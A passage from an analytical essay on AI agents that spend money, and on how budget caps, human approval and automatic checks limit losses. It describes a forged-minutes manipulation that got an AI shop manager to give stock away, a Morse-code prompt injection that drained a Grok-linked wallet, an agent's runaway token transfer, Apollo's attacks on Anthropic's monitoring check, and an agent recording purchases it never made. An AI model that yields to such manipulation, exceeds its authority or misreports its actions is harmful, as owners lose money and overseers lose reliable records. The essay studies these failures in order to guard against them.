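In the second version, the agent had a newer model and an AI manager, and could place orders of up to $80 without human approval. It rejected requests for price cuts until a reporter produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the manager's authority. The manager first demanded proof, but gave in after discussing it with the agent, and everything was free again. The $80 limit could not prevent this loss, because giving away stock involves no payment.

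### A market where the worse agent went unnoticed

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long market in which agents traded 69 employees' belongings. Each agent had $100 to spend and could close a deal without asking its owner. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, as Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in parallel to compare models. In two of them, each employee had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees exchanged goods from only one version, in which every agent used Opus, and they didn't learn which version was real until they had answered a survey about all four.

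| | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra an Opus seller received for the same item | $2.68 |
| Amount an Opus buyer saved on the same item | $2.45 |
| Average price of an item | $20.05 |
| Average fairness rating of Opus deals, where 4 is perfectly fair | 4.05 |
| Average fairness rating of Haiku deals | 4.06 |

A Haiku buyer therefore paid more than an Opus buyer, by about 12% of the average price. The fairness ratings didn't reflect this difference. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 35% of the time.

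If those 28 people had chosen an agent by how much they liked the results, 11 would have kept the one that got worse prices. The $100 budget kept the loss small, but people might not notice even a much larger overpayment without a second agent's prices to compare. Some mistakes are easier to spot, such as when one agent in the real market bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had.

The experiment can't show whether people would stay unaware for long. It lasted a week, the participants were volunteers from Anthropic's staff, and many were trading items worth about $12. Someone who used an agent to buy a car might compare prices more carefully.

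### Two drained wallets

Larger losses have come from agents that control digital currency. In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away all its holdings of one token. According to ForkLog, its creator, Nik Pash, had given it a wallet with $50,000 and told it to turn that into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent, and the wallet received 5% of the supply.

A stranger on X asked the agent for 4 SOL (about $310 in cryptocurrency) to pay for medical treatment. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) reports that the agent should have sent 52,439 of its tokens to match that value but sent 52.4 million. Pash blamed a crash that had erased the agent's record of the conversation, after which it no longer accounted for tokens it already held. The transfer was worth between $250,000 and $450,000 on paper, but the recipient could get only about $40,000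 for the tokens.

Whatever limits the wallet had did not stop the whole holding from leaving in one payment. A per-transaction limit of $500 would have allowed the intended gift and blocked the actual one, provided the wallet could price the token. A cap that counted only the currency Pash had deposited would not have stopped the transfer. Fireblocks advises keeping a small balance in an agent's account, but this limits losses only if strangers can't add to the balance.

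In May 2026 an attacker took tokens worth about $174,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on X. Bankr, a service that carries out transactions requested in posts, had created the wallet. According to ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*, the attacker gave the wallet a Bankr membership token, which expanded the range of transfers it could make, and then sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok turned the message into a transfer instruction, and Bankr carried it out.

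Grok's wallet had a restriction, but an outsider could remove it with a gift. A spending limit doesn't cap an agent's losses if a counterparty can raise it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr's team said it held no keys and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet. About 80% of the money was returned after people identified and contacted the attacker, leaving a loss of roughly $35,000.

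Both cases appear in the OECD's public list of AI incidents. The entry on the second, OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), also points to weak wallet permissions, although AI wrote the summary. Such lists include losses that made the news but not the number of wallets that worked properly, so they can't show how often agents lose their owners' money.

### How often people approve

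The best data on human approval come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked its users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later report, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a task. They may have wanted a different approach rather than spotted a danger, but they apparently thought more about whole plans than about single steps. A shopper might likewise pay more attention to a list of purchases proposed for the month than to 30 separate requests. Seeing the purchases together would also help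 an owner catch the cycle behind the $60 headphone upgrade discussed earlier.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

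The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and people may look harder when their own money is at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to justify asking for approval less often. Humans scored better in an independent browser game, where players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. Scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players missed about a third of the threats in more than 40,000 rounds. But the players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats, a far higher share than real users meet.

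Players also missed more attacks when the danger was harder to see. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 52.5% of attacks hidden behind a familiar script name, even though the game displayed the script's contents just above the request. A bad purchase will often resemble the hidden attack, because the payment looks normal even when the owner already has a snowboard or another shop charges half as much.

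People ignored computer warnings before AI agents existed. In a 2013 study cited by tianpan.co (2026), Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings that a website's connection might not be secure. Those warnings interrupted users and took deliberate effort to dismiss, whereas approving a payment may take one tap.

### Bad purchases that would still get through

Suppose a wallet requires approval above $200, and a dishonest seller gets an agent to request one worthless $250 purchase after another. If the owner is as attentive as Anthropic's testers, each purchase has an 86.4% chance of getting through. The owner cancels the agent's mandate the first time they refuse a purchase. If *c* is the chance of catching each one, the average number that get through first is

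(1 − *c*) ÷ *c*

The table applies this formula to the catch rates from the two experiments. The last column adds a $1,000 budget cap, which allows at most four purchases.

| Approver | Bad requests caught | Average loss without a cap | Average loss with a $1,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | No bound | $1,000 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | $4,750 | $881 |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | $1,588 | $703 |
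| Testers early in a session | 17% | $1,221 | $641 |
| Players of the browser game | 66.3% | $127 | $125 |
| Anthropic's automatic check | 89% | $31 | $31 |

With a cap in place, approval by someone like the average tester reduces the loss by only about 30%. Without a cap, approval limits the average loss but not the worst case. The calculation assumes that each request has the same independent chance of being caught, which overstates the protection provided by people who approve requests without looking. In the browser game, 7% of players approved everything, and only a budget cap would protect an owner who did that.

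Many owners would also switch approval off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests disabled. If a quarter of bad purchases faced no approval and the rest faced someone like the average tester, about 90% would get through:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.864 ≈ 0.90

Lowering the approval threshold can increase losses if the extra requests wear people out. Suppose an agent makes two bad purchases of $250 and eight of $50. With a $200 threshold, the owner sees only the two large ones, catches 17% of them and saves $85 on average. With a $20 threshold, the owner sees all ten, along with many harmless requests. If the catch rate falls to 5%, the average saving drops to $45. However, the testers tired within a single session, and a shopper who receives two requests a day might not tire the same way.

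### Software as the approver

The automatic check in the table is a language model that reviews Claude Code's actions before they run. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands that the testers saw. The testers added little protection beyond this check. They had refused six of the 116 commands it allowed, so requiring both approvals would still have let through 110 of the 1,053, or about 10%.

The check did much better than the AI manager in the vending trials, although both used Claude models. One likely reason is that the check reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations because it found that they could sway the check. The newsroom's AI manager gave in after discussing the forged minutes with the shopkeeper. A shopping agent's approver might also do better if it saw the owner's request, the product and the price but not the agent's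 reasons for buying.

The check was less reliable on real mistakes. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude Code had tried to do more than its user had authorised. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. Purchases would raise the same difficulty, since a request for "something nice for the kitchen" could authorise a $20 vase or a $900 mixer.

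### What owners did after a loss

These owners mostly kept agents that lost money and changed what surrounded them. According to the argument about selection pressure, owners would replace or repair such agents.

| Case | Response to the loss | Limits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop | Newer models, better tools and compulsory checks | A person still handled payments |
| Newsroom trial, first version | Newer model and an AI manager | Looser, with no human approval for orders up to $80 |
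| Newsroom trial, second version | Andon Labs ended the trial | Not applicable |
| Lobstar Wilde | The agent stayed in use | The agent went on offering smaller gifts |

After the first phase, Anthropic suggested that training might eventually teach a model to make sound business decisions, but it did not train a model for the office shop in the second phase. The newer models came from its general development work and would have replaced Sonnet 3.7 even if the shop had made a profit. The shop's losses led to better tools and procedures, but there is no sign that they changed any model's preferences.

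These owners are also unusual because Anthropic and Andon Labs wanted to learn how agents fail. A $1,000 loss that exposed several faults may have been worthwhile to them, but a family that lost $1,000 through its shopping agent would probably react differently. The record on Lobstar Wilde is even more limited. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) reports that it continued to offer gifts, but was published only days after the transfer.

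Apollo Research, a safety testing company, attacked Anthropic's automatic check with synthetic examples and shared some of those that worked. Anthropic responded by giving the check more information about the systems it was protecting, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. When a guardrail is easier to improve than the agent, developers may respond to a failure by improving the guardrail.

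### Looser limits as trust grows

People also loosen limits when nothing has gone wrong. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The comparison covers people who had signed up within the previous five months, so those with 750 sessions averaged about five or more a day and may have differed from lighter users from the start.

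The experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that they had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. This suits programming, where a user can often undo a bad edit, better than payments, where the money may be gone by the time the owner interrupts. A shop might give a refund, but the owner of a digital currency wallet usually depends on the recipient's goodwill to get the money back.

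Users who are annoyed by approval requests can loosen limits as much as users who trust the agent. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, describes users who respond to constant requests by approving everything automatically. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. In August Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. In its tests, the check protected users better than the routine human approval it replaced.

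Andon Labs has raised its agents' budgets much faster. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, it opened a store there in April 2026, less than six months after the newsroom trial, and gave the agent running it, Luna, $100,000 and a three-year lease. Luna's budget is 100 times the vending agent's starting balance. If the risk is that an agent wastes its whole budget, Luna would need to be 100 times less likely to do so for the average loss to stay the same.

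There is some evidence of improvement. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that earlier agents kept buying because they didn't understand how close they were to bankruptcy, and that Luna understands its finances better, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. In a later test, another of the company's agents rejected a forged letter from *Fortune* journalists, a trick similar to the one that had worked in the newsroom. But that agent also lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Luna had also placed large unnecessary orders within two weeks of opening.
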